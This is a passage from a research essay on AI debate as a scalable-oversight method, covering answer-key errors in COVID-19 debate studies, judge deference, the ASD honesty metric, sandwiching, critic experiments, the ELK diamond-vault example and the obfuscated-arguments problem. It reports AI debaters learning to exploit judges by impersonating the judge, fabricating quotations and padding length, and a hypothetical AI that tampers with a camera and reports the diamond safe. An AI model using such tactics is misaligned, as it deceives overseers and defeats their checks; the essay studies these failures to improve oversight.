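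### The fact-check that PolitiFact withdrew

Fact-checkers can report the expert consensus faithfully and still have to take back their verdict. On 15 September 2020, the virologist Li-Meng Yan told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that the virus behind COVID-19 was "a man-made virus created in the lab". The next day PolitiFact gave this claim its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire". Its article, *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory* (Funke, 2020), cited public health authorities and a scientific consensus that the virus had come from bats, and stated that the virus's genetic structure ruled out laboratory manipulation.

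On 17 May 2021, PolitiFact removed the fact-check from its database but kept the text online as an archive. The editors explained in a note that their sources had included researchers who asserted that the virus could not have been manipulated, and that this assertion was "now more widely disputed". They now considered Yan's claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute".

The withdrawal doesn't show that Yan was right. The virus's origin hadn't changed between September 2020 and May 2021, but experts no longer agreed as widely that manipulation was impossible. PolitiFact went from its strongest possible "false" rating to no rating. A researcher building an answer key from PolitiFact's database could have included Yan's claim as a falsehood in January 2021, but would not have found it there that June.

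PolitiFact treated a very similar claim differently. In February 2020, its article *Health misinformation site promotes conspiracy about coronavirus* (2020) gave a "False" rating to a website's claim that scientists had engineered the virus in a lab. The editors added a similar note to that article on the same day in May 2021, but they kept the rating because the claim lacked evidence. They considered both claims unsupported, but still counted one as false and gave the other no verdict. An answer key that allows only "true" and "false" cannot distinguish a claim that the evidence contradicts from one that merely lacks support.

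Both ratings concerned whether the virus was man-made. A laboratory accident is a separate possibility, because a natural virus could infect a researcher studying it and spread from there. Funke pointed out in 2020 that the evidence against a man-made virus did not rule out an accidental escape. Kim and Kertscher (2021), in PolitiFact's longer report, *Debating the origins of the COVID-19 virus*, wrote that scientists had generally concluded that the virus resembled natural ones. Researchers were paying more attention to a possible leak, but had found nothing conclusive. The Rutgers chemist Richard Ebright told PolitiFact, in an article carried by Poynter (2021), that the data at that time fitted a natural accident and a laboratory accident equally well.

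A yes-or-no question helped sort judges into sceptics and mainstream believers for the COVID-19 debates, but it did not allow for this distinction. Rahman and colleagues described the mainstream group as holding the scientific consensus view. Yet four years before the study appeared, PolitiFact had withdrawn its verdict on the claim that the virus was man-made, though it still found no evidence that the claim was true.

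## Does a high score show more than agreement with experts?

The answer key for the COVID-19 debates records whether a single abstract supported each claim, so some of its labels are probably wrong. A few wrong labels have little effect on the comparison between debate and consultancy, but they are a much bigger problem for judging whether debate would work where experts are mistaken. A judge can score well just by repeating what experts believe.

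### From agreement to accuracy

On a true-or-false claim, a verdict matches the key in two cases: when both are right and when both are wrong. Call the judge's true accuracy t, the share of correct labels in the key k, and the agreement score a. If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the key, both are right with probability tk and both are wrong with probability (1 − t)(1 − k). Adding the two gives the score:

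a = tk + (1 − t)(1 − k)

Rearranging it gives the true accuracy behind a published score:

t = (a + k − 1) / (2k − 1)

Nobody has measured k for the COVID-19 claims. Suppose it is 95%, which would make about six of the 121 labels wrong. The debate judges' true accuracy would then be 72.3% rather than the measured 70.1%, and the consultancy judges' would be 61.1% rather than 60.0%. Debate's lead would grow from 10.1 points to 11.2. Random errors in a key pull every score towards 50%, which narrows the gaps between scores but preserves their order as long as the key is right more than half the time.

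Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, found a similar compression of scores in medicine. They used 500 sets of labels for chest X-rays, each from five radiologists, and treated the majority's answer as correct. Three other radiologists who read the same images matched that answer 95% of the time when the first five were unanimous, but only 63% of the time, not far above a coin toss, when the five split three to two. The compression also hid real differences in skill. At spotting medical devices in the images, two leading AI models trailed the radiologists by more than 22 points on the unanimous cases but scored slightly higher than them on the split ones.

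Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how strongly the experts agree. Debate researchers could do the same, but they would first need several specialists to label each COVID-19 claim. This would show which answers in the answer key are uncertain, though it wouldn't reveal a mistake that all the specialists share.

Shared mistakes are also where the formula breaks down. It assumes that judges and keys go wrong on different claims, but they may well go wrong on the same ones if both rely on the same authorities. Imagine 100 claims, five of which have the wrong label:

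| Judge | Agreement score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the key | 100% | 95% |
| Is always right | 95% | 100% |
| Is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the key's | 90.5% | 95% |

Choosing between the two judges by score would mean picking the worse one, because the judge who copies the key gets a perfect score despite being wrong about five claims, while the judge who is never wrong loses five points.

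However the errors fall, the score can differ from true accuracy by no more than the share of wrong labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the debate judges' true accuracy is between 65.1% and 75.1%, and the consultancy judges' is between 55.0% and 65.0%. These ranges don't overlap, so debate's lead over consultancy in these sessions would hold even in the worst case, provided the mislabelled claims came up equally often in both formats. If 6% of the labels are wrong, the ranges overlap and the lead is no longer guaranteed. The 6.9-point gain from before a debate to after it is guaranteed only if fewer than about 3.5% of the labels are wrong.

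The worst case is far-fetched, because every debate judge would have to get every mislabelled claim wrong and every consultancy judge would have to get those same claims right. But a milder version is quite possible. If debates are good at showing judges which answer the authorities prefer, they will raise accuracy on correctly labelled claims and lower it on mislabelled ones.

The published scores support the conclusion that these judges agreed with the research literature more often after a debate. If the key is about as accurate as most people would guess, the judges were also right more often. But we can tell almost nothing from the scores about how the judges did on the mislabelled claims. If the key mislabels five claims out of 100, a judge who scores 95% might be right about everything, or might share all five of the key's errors and add five more, for a true accuracy of 90%. Someone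 overseeing an AI that knows more than the experts would care most about the five mislabelled claims.

### Could the judges have been deferring?

Deference, or following the authorities without weighing the evidence, is often sensible. The patient with the antibiotic can't assess clinical trials, so she is usually right to trust a health agency over an anonymous website. But a judge who succeeds by deferring will fail when the authorities are wrong, and a score based on the authorities' answers won't show that failure.

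Rahman and colleagues gave the two sides separate pools of sources, one factual and one of misinformation, which made deference easy. A judge who knew nothing about viruses could have picked the winner by noticing that one debater quoted a national health agency and the other quoted an obscure website. The AI judges were even instructed to evaluate the credibility of the sources before giving a verdict.

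Rahman and colleagues' published transcripts suggest that reputation was often a poorer guide than this design implies. One debate was about the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus, which is false according to the answer key. The debater defending the claim cited NHS Blood and Transplant, a British health body, which had found that 43% of male donors and 29% of female donors had plasma rich enough in antibodies for a trial. The opponent cited the Institut Pasteur, a French research institute, for evidence that men's antibodies decline faster, but conceded that men may have more at first. The judge, a sceptic who had first answered "false", decided that the opponent was changing the subject and switched to "true".

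Both debaters had the support of a respected institution, so reputation couldn't have settled the matter, and the judge's written explanation was about the argument. The judge seems to have decided carefully, but the study counts this as a switch from right to wrong, even though neither debater denied that men tend to have more antibodies early on.

Other transcripts show the same mixture of sources. In a debate about whether children run a high risk of complications, both sides cited the same web pages from the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic. In a consultancy, an adviser who was assigned the wrong answer about air conditioning cited the World Health Organization and persuaded a judge to abandon the right one. But the published transcripts are a small selection, chosen mostly to show changes of mind. Nobody has reported how often the sources revealed the answer across all 448 debates.

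AI judges can defer to experts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI judges compared labeled answers. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two answers changed how often the judges chose the first answer by 18 percentage points. Swapping "human" and "unknown" changed it by 7 points. The judges never mentioned the labels when they explained their choices, so an AI judge's stated reasons are not a reliable way to detect deference.

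*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) distinguishes bare deference from "evidence re-weighting", which is harder to spot. In evidence re-weighting, an AI judge given a hint about the right verdict still discusses the same facts, but interprets them less favourably to fit the hint. Its reasons would look like an honest assessment of the evidence.

An AI judge may not need to see a source, because it has probably learned the accepted answer in training. GPT-4o, for example, had a huge amount of text about COVID-19 to learn from. Asking the judge for an answer before the debate, as both teams did, shows how much it already knows, and the AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues were usually right at that stage. But subtracting the starting score only partly removes the problem. A detail in an argument may let the model connect the claim with something it learned in training, and the improvement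 would then look like the result of good debating.

The debaters have the same background knowledge, which can affect what they write. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a consistent line of argument because they were concerned that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position and express it in different words. A debater that keeps half-conceding the point gives the judge a strong clue to the accepted answer.

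### Evidence that the judges did more than defer

Some results don't fit the idea that judges simply sided with the experts. Judges with mainstream views started at 64.2%, barely ahead of the sceptics at 62.0%. If general trust in scientists were enough to settle these claims, the mainstream judges should have started well ahead.

The claims are so specific that knowing which side of the public argument scientists are on doesn't help much. Someone who trusts health agencies about vaccines still has to guess whether talking can leave droplets in the air for 8 to 14 minutes, or whether ferrets and humans pass on the virus in the same way.

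The sceptics also improved by 7.0 points during the debates, almost exactly as much as the mainstream judges. People who reject official advice on vaccines and masks seem unlikely to change their minds just because a debater mentions a health agency. This suggests that the sceptics weren't simply deferring to authority, but they may distrust the authorities on vaccines and still accept a hospital's figures about children.

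In 83 consultancy sessions, the judge began with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one. The judge switched in 75% of these. In 140 others, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, and the judge switched in 51%. The adviser was GPT-4o in both groups, so a habit of believing the AI can't explain the difference. The correct arguments were more convincing, perhaps because their evidence was better or because they came with better-known sources.

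The human judges probably did not score 70% merely by recalling what scientists think. It is much harder to rule out that they learned during the debate which side the authorities were on and followed them. For AI judges, neither explanation can be ruled out.

### How to tell deference from judgment

One option is to debate questions that have no experts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used short detective stories. Two AI debaters with access to the whole story accused different suspects, and a person who hadn't read it had to pick the culprit. The story's writer had decided who did it, so the answer key was correct by definition and there was no scientific consensus to follow.

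Even with the experts removed, judges could be swayed by how an argument was written as well as by the evidence. Liu and colleagues rewrote some arguments in styles meant to exploit common biases. They made some longer, filled others with technical jargon, built some around a fallacy, and repeated a first impression in others. Across 369 judges, these changes moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The true effect is plausibly between 3 and 14 points. It may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge in a trial run.

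Liu and colleagues gave each style sometimes to the right side and sometimes to the wrong one, so they could separate the style's influence from the influence of the truth. Researchers could vary appeals to authority in the same way, and the COVID-19 claims would be a good place to start.

The easiest experiment would show a new group of judges only the claim and the names of the sources on each side. If they matched the key about 70% of the time, the arguments in the full debates would have added little beyond the names. If they stayed at around 63%, reputation alone would not explain the improvement. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI judges by comparing versions of an answer that keep only the source names, only the evidence, or only the extra length. The version that sways the judges most points to the cause.

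A stricter version would change only the source named for the evidence. Half the judges might read that the antibody figures came from NHS Blood and Transplant, and the other half that they came from an unfamiliar website. *Grounded but Not Immune* includes a similar test for AI judges that varies only the claimed source of an opinion. With human judges, the researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards.

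Another group could read a single sentence stating what most scientists in the field think, without any arguments. Their score would show how well people can do just by deferring to scientists. Somebody would first have to establish what most scientists think, since the answer key doesn't record it.

Debate judges could score below that group without having weighed the evidence, if they tried to follow the experts but misjudged which side the experts were on. Researchers could check by asking every judge after the debate whether the claim is true and what most experts believe about it. Judges who defer will nearly always give the same answer to both questions. A judge who replies that most specialists recommend seven days of the antibiotic, but that the trials support five, must be relying on something other than expert opinion.

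Researchers could also remove the appeals to authority from the debates, keeping the donor figures of 43% and 29% but deleting the name of the organisation that produced them. A drop in the score would be ambiguous, because judges have good reason to give a large health body's figures more weight than a stranger's, and because debaters could invent studies if no sources were named. Software could confirm that each quotation is genuine without revealing its source, much as it did in the reading-comprehension debates. That would prevent invention, but judges would still have no way to tell a good study from a bad one.

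### Did the judge find the real mistake?

A judge who has followed the debate should be able to point out what is wrong with the losing side's argument. Debate studies rarely check whether judges can. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) argues that without such a check, researchers can't be confident that good verdicts on today's questions will carry over to harder ones.

Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets covering subjects such as medicine, law, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Each contains long answers to difficult questions, and experts have marked the errors in the flawed ones. A judge first decides whether an answer is correct or flawed, then tries to identify the mistake. The researchers found that skill at the first task doesn't guarantee skill at the second. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as two stronger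 models at recognising flawed answers, but much worse at explaining the flaws.

Human experts showed a gap too. Lawyers correctly classified 90% of the sentences they read in legal arguments, but when a sentence was flawed, their description of the flaw matched the reference description only 59% of the time. Some of this gap comes from the method, because another AI model decided whether two descriptions matched, and two lawyers can correctly identify different flaws in the same sentence.

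A debate study could adopt the idea by asking judges to name the step where the losing argument fails, then comparing their answers with faults that specialists marked in advance. A judge who just picked the side with the famous sources would do badly. The judge in the antibody debate passed a version of this test unprompted by pointing out that the opponent had changed the subject.

This check can show that a judge followed the reasoning, but it still depends on experts. If they are wrong about a question, the step they mark as the mistake may be the correct one. This is a practical problem in one of the *FindTheFlaws* datasets, which contains 319 medical exam questions. Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose four-fifths of them because GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave an answer that differed from the official one. The doctors who worked through the questions spent about half an hour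 on each and could look things up, yet individually they agreed with the official answers only 51% to 59% of the time.

For 97 of the questions, neither of the two assigned doctors chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether the doctors were wrong, the key was wrong, or British-trained doctors follow different practices from those in the American exam. They set these questions aside. Choosing questions where a capable model disagrees with the key makes a dataset harder, but it also picks up questions where the key is wrong.

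Outside information may have changed one doctor's score in the same dataset. After the first 149 questions, the researchers told the doctors that, according to the key, the model had answered only 20% of such questions correctly. One doctor, who answered all 319 questions, agreed with the key on 46% of them before the announcement and 58% after. The doctor's agreement with the model fell from 69% to 58%. The other doctors' answers showed no such change, and the later questions were different, so the announcement may not have been the cause. If it was, it raised the doctor's score by 12 points without providing any new medical evidence.

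### Measuring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They describe a hypothetical scheme called OpenTrust, in which an AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. The OpenTrust judge would therefore score above 90% on those problems, even though nobody would be overseeing the AI.

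They propose to measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Suppose an AI argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability of p<sub>T</sub>. In a separate run, the AI argues for the false answer, and the judge gives that one a probability of p<sub>F</sub>. The agent score difference (ASD) is:

ASD = log p<sub>T</sub> − log p<sub>F</sub>

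If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. A positive difference means that an AI trained on the judge's verdicts would have a reason to be honest. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero, as it should be for a scheme that rewards lies and truth equally.

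The consultancy results from the COVID-19 study resemble the 0.8 and 0.6 example. By Rahman and colleagues' published counts, judges sided with the adviser in 84% of the sessions where the adviser was right and 63% of those where the adviser was wrong. If these shares stand in for the judges' probabilities, the ASD is about 0.29. In the debates, judges sided with the correct debater 70% of the time and the incorrect one 30% of the time, which gives an ASD of about 0.85. This calculation is rough and has the same problems with session order and judge selection, but it shows what the measure adds, which is that lying to these judges usually worked for a lone adviser and usually failed in a debate.

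The ASD adds little for debate by itself. When two copies of the same model argue at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy we treat as the AI being tested. The two probabilities then add up to 1, and the ASD contains the same information as the judge's score. The ASD is more useful for comparing debate with methods that have only one speaker, or with a judge who gets no help.

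Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with the small model GPT-4o-mini as judge. On a version of the measure with a maximum of 2, debate scored around 1.4 and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. But the judge scored 1.24 with no arguments, so most of debate's lead over consultancy came from consultancy's poor results. The experiment was a small demonstration with models that are now old, so it is weak evidence of how large the differences would be today.

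Calculating the ASD requires an answer key, as setting up a debate does, because researchers must assign the AI the true answer in one run and the false one in the other. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this and add that methods that do well on their benchmark may work only in fields where the truth is available.

If a label is wrong, p<sub>T</sub> and p<sub>F</sub> are swapped and the result changes sign. A judge who rewards the AI for defending a false answer then appears to be rewarding honesty. A judge who always sided with the specialists would get an excellent ASD if the specialists had written the answer key. In the antibiotic example, the specialists believe the patient needs seven days of treatment, but five are enough. A chatbot trained on that judge's verdicts would learn to tell the patient to keep taking the drug after day five.

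## Can success below expert level support trust above it?

Debate researchers hope to develop an oversight method using questions that experts can check, learn how far to trust it, and then apply it to questions that experts can't check.

### The case for expert answer keys

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this approach in 2021 and called it sandwiching. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into an experimental design. The AI sits between people who know less and experts who know more. The first group tries to get reliable work out of the AI without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end.

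Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, along with debunked studies and social media posts. A group of people with no medical training tries to make it give only sound advice, without consulting doctors or textbooks. Once the group is satisfied, doctors examine the advice. If it is bad, the group revises its method and tries again. The aim is to find a method that works on the first attempt for many kinds of task, so that "we will no longer need the experts".

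There is a good argument that it can. A method that can't help laypeople catch mistakes a specialist would spot is unlikely to help them catch mistakes no specialist would spot, so experiments scored against expert answers can rule out bad methods with little effort. Success is also some evidence that a method will work above expert level. The patient with the antibiotic can't tell whether specialists have answered her question correctly. Either way, she has only the arguments in front of her. If debate leads people like her to the right answer when specialists know it, it might do the same when they don't.

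Bowman and colleagues tested the design with an ordinary chatbot rather than a debate. Two groups of five people each answered 100 questions, one group on specialist exams and the other on long stories that they had only five minutes to read. With the chatbot's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without help. The researchers left out one person from each group who had scored 84% or more without help. Both had beaten the chatbot's best score, so they couldn't stand in for overseers who know less than the AI.

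The researchers also simplified Cotra's design by using existing answer labels instead of live experts. Debate studies usually do the same. This saves money, but no specialist reads the debates, so nobody notices when a judge reaches the right answer for a bad reason.

To get from a good score in such an experiment to trust in debate beyond expert level, we need three premises:

1. The judge in the experiment knows less than the AI, much as human overseers will.
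2. Debate closes part of the gap, because the opponent points out flaws that the judge can check.
3. Debate will work in the same way on questions that no expert can check.

### How far behind is the judge?

In most of these experiments the judge knows less, but the gap is often small or of a simple kind. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model through debate on mathematics problems, the judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself, and the trained model solved 74.7%. The two models also had similar designs and training data. Kenton and colleagues accept that people overseeing a superhuman AI might make quite different mistakes, but they add that their set-up may be realistic if developers use each generation of models to judge the next.

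Human judges are further behind the debaters, but Carro and colleagues point out that the questions in their study are hard only because the facts are unfamiliar, not because they require long chains of reasoning. A judge who doesn't know whether supersonic airliners existed can catch up by learning one fact. Sometimes the judge even has the advantage, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues suspect in *Confirmation Bias* that this advantage helped earlier oversight experiments succeed.

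These studies support the premise that the judge knows less than the debaters, but mostly where the judge lacks facts. Missing concepts are a harder problem, because a debater can't teach the judge a concept in a hundred words.

### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, directly studied how debate closes the gap. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether to agree. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then ruled the solution correct or incorrect. Neither copy had to defend a position it considered wrong. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution without a critic. Automatic tests determined which solutions were actually correct.

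The gains below are in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
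| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, although the gain for Qwen3.5-122B shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all of the benefit, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

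The size of the gap between debater and judge doesn't explain the pattern. The judge in the bottom row is further behind its debater than the judge in the third row, yet the critic didn't help. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of merely summarising them. In a sample of correct verdicts they reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done some checking of its own in 82% of those it reached without a critic and 31% of those it reached with one. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs of models.

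Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives two examples that show the difference. One programming task asked for a tree (a branching diagram) of n points in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a requested total, s. The proposed program rejected a request only when s was less than n. The critic replied that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, so with three points the program would accept a request for a total of three, even though the minimum is five. The judge had approved the program when there was no critic, but it rejected the program after working through this case.

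In the other example, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks describing a special rule for zero that the program didn't contain, and confidently dismissed the objection. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar in 2024 when they read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge got wrong. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of them, and the losing debater had often already identified the flaw.

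Debate can close part of the gap when a critic reduces a large question to a small one that the judge then checks. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic is better than the judge on a labelled sample before relying on debate. No labelled sample exists beyond expert level, so an overseer couldn't measure whether the critic's objections were any good, but could still read the transcripts to see whether the judge was checking them.

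### Training the debaters to win

The models in that experiment had no training in debate. An AI rewarded according to a judge's verdicts will also learn whatever else sways the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' training study, a model trained without a critic began to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and it was doing this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. This behaviour did not develop when the model was trained with a critic.

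Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of what the model lost by relying on a fallible judge. Debate also helped when the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning, and helped more when the solver could answer the critic.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50 to 150 words. Against the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

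Without an answer key, a developer could notice a critic that wins nearly every debate but would find it much harder to spot one that wins a little too often. The 150-word limit also restricts honest critics, who may need more space to explain a subtle error. The study is good evidence that debate can still work after training when the judge is slightly weaker than the debaters and the answers are clear-cut. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefit carries over to subjects where nobody can verify the answers.

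### Two systems with the same score

Even if debate passes every test that experts can mark, more than one kind of AI may be able to pass those tests. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The owners watch through a camera but can't follow the AI's complicated actions. Those actions might stop a thief, or they might let the diamond go and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there.

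The owners could train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would use simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope it keeps answering honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two systems this training might produce. A "direct translator" puts into words what the AI itself has worked out about the room. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

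In the simple cases, people believe the truth, so the two systems give the same answers and get the same scores. Their answers differ when the AI tampers with the camera too skilfully for anyone to notice. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Nothing in the training favours the honest system. If the owners mislabelled even one of the simple cases, training would favour the human simulator, because it would reproduce their mistake.

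Two medical chatbots could differ in the same way, with one reporting what the clinical trials imply and the other predicting what specialists would say. Both give the same answer on every infection the specialists understand, and debates between copies of either chatbot could lead judges to that answer. On the patient's infection, where specialists recommend seven days of treatment but five are enough, the first chatbot says five and the second says seven. Judges can't distinguish the two chatbots using only questions that specialists get right, however many they ask.

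The example shows that a good score doesn't guarantee honesty on harder questions, but it leaves open whether training will produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two would emerge, and they were looking for a method that works even in the worst case.

Debate is a possible solution, because the opponent may know about the tampering and gains by exposing it. This works only if the opponent finds the flaw in the other side's case and the judge recognises it.

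### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran debates between people on physics questions and found that an opponent can know an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and illustrate it with a number so large that nobody has been able to find its prime factors. An honest debater says the number has factors and cites a reliable mathematical test. A dishonest debater says it has none, and splits that claim into two parts, that there are no factors below some value X and that there are none above it.

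At least one of the two halves of the dishonest claim is false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. They can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof behind the honest debater's test. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, since the two arguments look so different, but they built less obvious versions for every physics question they studied.

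A debater using this method chooses a smaller claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim supports their answer, then repeat this with another claim. After many rounds, the argument rests on several false claims scattered among true ones, and neither debater knows which are false.

The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. One honest argument in the physics debates had around 30 steps, with less than half of it written out. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 steps, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all 30 hold is 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or about 74%. At 96% per step, the chance is 29%. A judge would have to be almost certain of every step to trust a long argument, even if it was sound.

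The opponent may lack a short reply because of how expertise works. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts can often be justifiably confident of an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check at every step. They rely on concepts they have learned to trust through experience. An AI that surpasses the experts may have concepts that no person shares. The chatbot might be right about the five days because of a pattern across thousands of patients that it can't break down into steps for anyone, even a specialist.

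*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds that a losing debater may deliberately complicate matters to make the outcome more random, as losing players do in Go. The short debates about COVID-19 and little-known technologies gave debaters few opportunities to do this. The analysis also doesn't apply directly to Elasky and colleagues' experiment, as they point out. A good score in any of these studies is therefore weak evidence that debate can cope with obfuscated arguments.

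### Blind spots that judges share with experts

Even when the opponent finds the flaw, the judge may not recognise it. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) warns that if judges make systematic errors, debaters can steer the argument towards their blind spots. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this judge hacking, and Carro and colleagues summarise their paper as showing that such errors could let dishonest debaters win.

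An expert answer key exposes these errors only when the experts don't share them. If lay judges overestimate the danger of a rare side effect and specialists don't, the mistakes will lower the judges' score, and researchers can look for a remedy. If the specialists overestimate it too, the score won't reveal the error, and a debater trained on the judges' verdicts could exploit it.

The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues avoided this problem because its answer key didn't come from experts. Slanted writing still swayed the judges, but recognising it may have protected some of them. Only 88 judges (30%) correctly identified the slanted side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

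Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63% of the time, against 41% otherwise). But there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, so those two may have been easier to solve.

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which styles to use, so they did not test whether an AI would discover such styles through training. Kenton and colleagues' long-winded critic suggests that an AI could. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that researchers have paid far too little attention to human judgment, although it affects every stage of alignment training.

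Voudouris proposes using juries, which help when the jurors make different mistakes. Suppose three jurors each independently have a 70% chance of being right. A majority vote is then right 78% of the time. But on a question where a common bias cuts each juror's chance to 40%, the vote is right only 35% of the time, worse than any single juror.

Carro and colleagues saw some of this with AI judges that discussed a debate in groups of seven, after instructions that gave some of them a false belief. When all seven were copies of one model, outnumbered judges abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In groups that mixed several models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed groups also had varied personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. A jury of specialists who all trained on the same textbooks could behave more like the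 copies than like the mixed groups.

### What theory can promise

Supporters of debate cite mathematical results as well as experiments, and these results could in principle hold at any level of ability. However, the original PSPACE theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano concluded that hopes based on it had been too optimistic. With realistic debaters, we can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify.

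Elasky and colleagues describe two later theoretical protocols by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras that were designed to do better. In "doubly-efficient debate" (2023), an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, and a dishonest opponent gains nothing from having vastly more. "Prover-estimator debate" (2025) is meant to reduce the risk from obfuscated arguments.

These results still depend on the people at the end of the process. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* represents a person as a function H, which takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. A procedure M determines when to consult the person and how to use the replies. The safety argument assumes that the combination, M(H), is safe. M can repeat a question to reduce the effect of random slips, but this doesn't help when most people give the same wrong answer, so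 M has to be designed to work around such errors.

Irving, who helped invent debate, writes in an online comment that if people are systematically biased, the ideal process that debate is meant to imitate may already be unsafe, however well the training goes. Irving thinks protocols may be able to tolerate some kinds of systematic error. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still treats the problem as unsolved, and its *Cognitive Science* research agenda includes the question of how to design evaluations that minimize such errors.

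Theory therefore gives a reason, independent of any expert answer key, to expect debate to work above expert level. But that reason relies on an assumption about human judgment that only experiments can test.

### Extending the trend

Another reply is to measure how oversight changes as the AI pulls further ahead, instead of relying on a single success. If performance held steady as the gap widened, that would be some reason to expect it to hold a little further. According to Elasky and colleagues, Engels and colleagues did this in 2025 with four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a contest over hidden flaws in code, and a war game. They measured the gap between overseer and AI in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. At any given gap, overseers succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games they succeeded less often as the AI became stronger.

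Other results suggest that the trend may not be smooth. Carro and colleagues read their own findings for AI judges, and the 2024 results of Kenton and colleagues, as a sign that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate. A judge close to the debaters' level has little to learn from them, and one far below can't assess their arguments. The human judges in the Carro study were presumably the furthest behind, yet they still benefited. Carro and colleagues call this reading tentative because they didn't vary the gap deliberately.

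Because oversight succeeds less often as the gap in ability widens, developers might have people oversee a slightly stronger AI, then use that AI to oversee the next. This keeps each gap within the range that researchers have tested, but mistakes can accumulate. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the steps are independent, all five steps in a chain succeed only 59% of the time. Researchers would also have to measure the 90% on questions with known answers, and nobody could check whether it still held once the chain passed expert level.

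## How often are experts wrong, and what does it take to improve on them?

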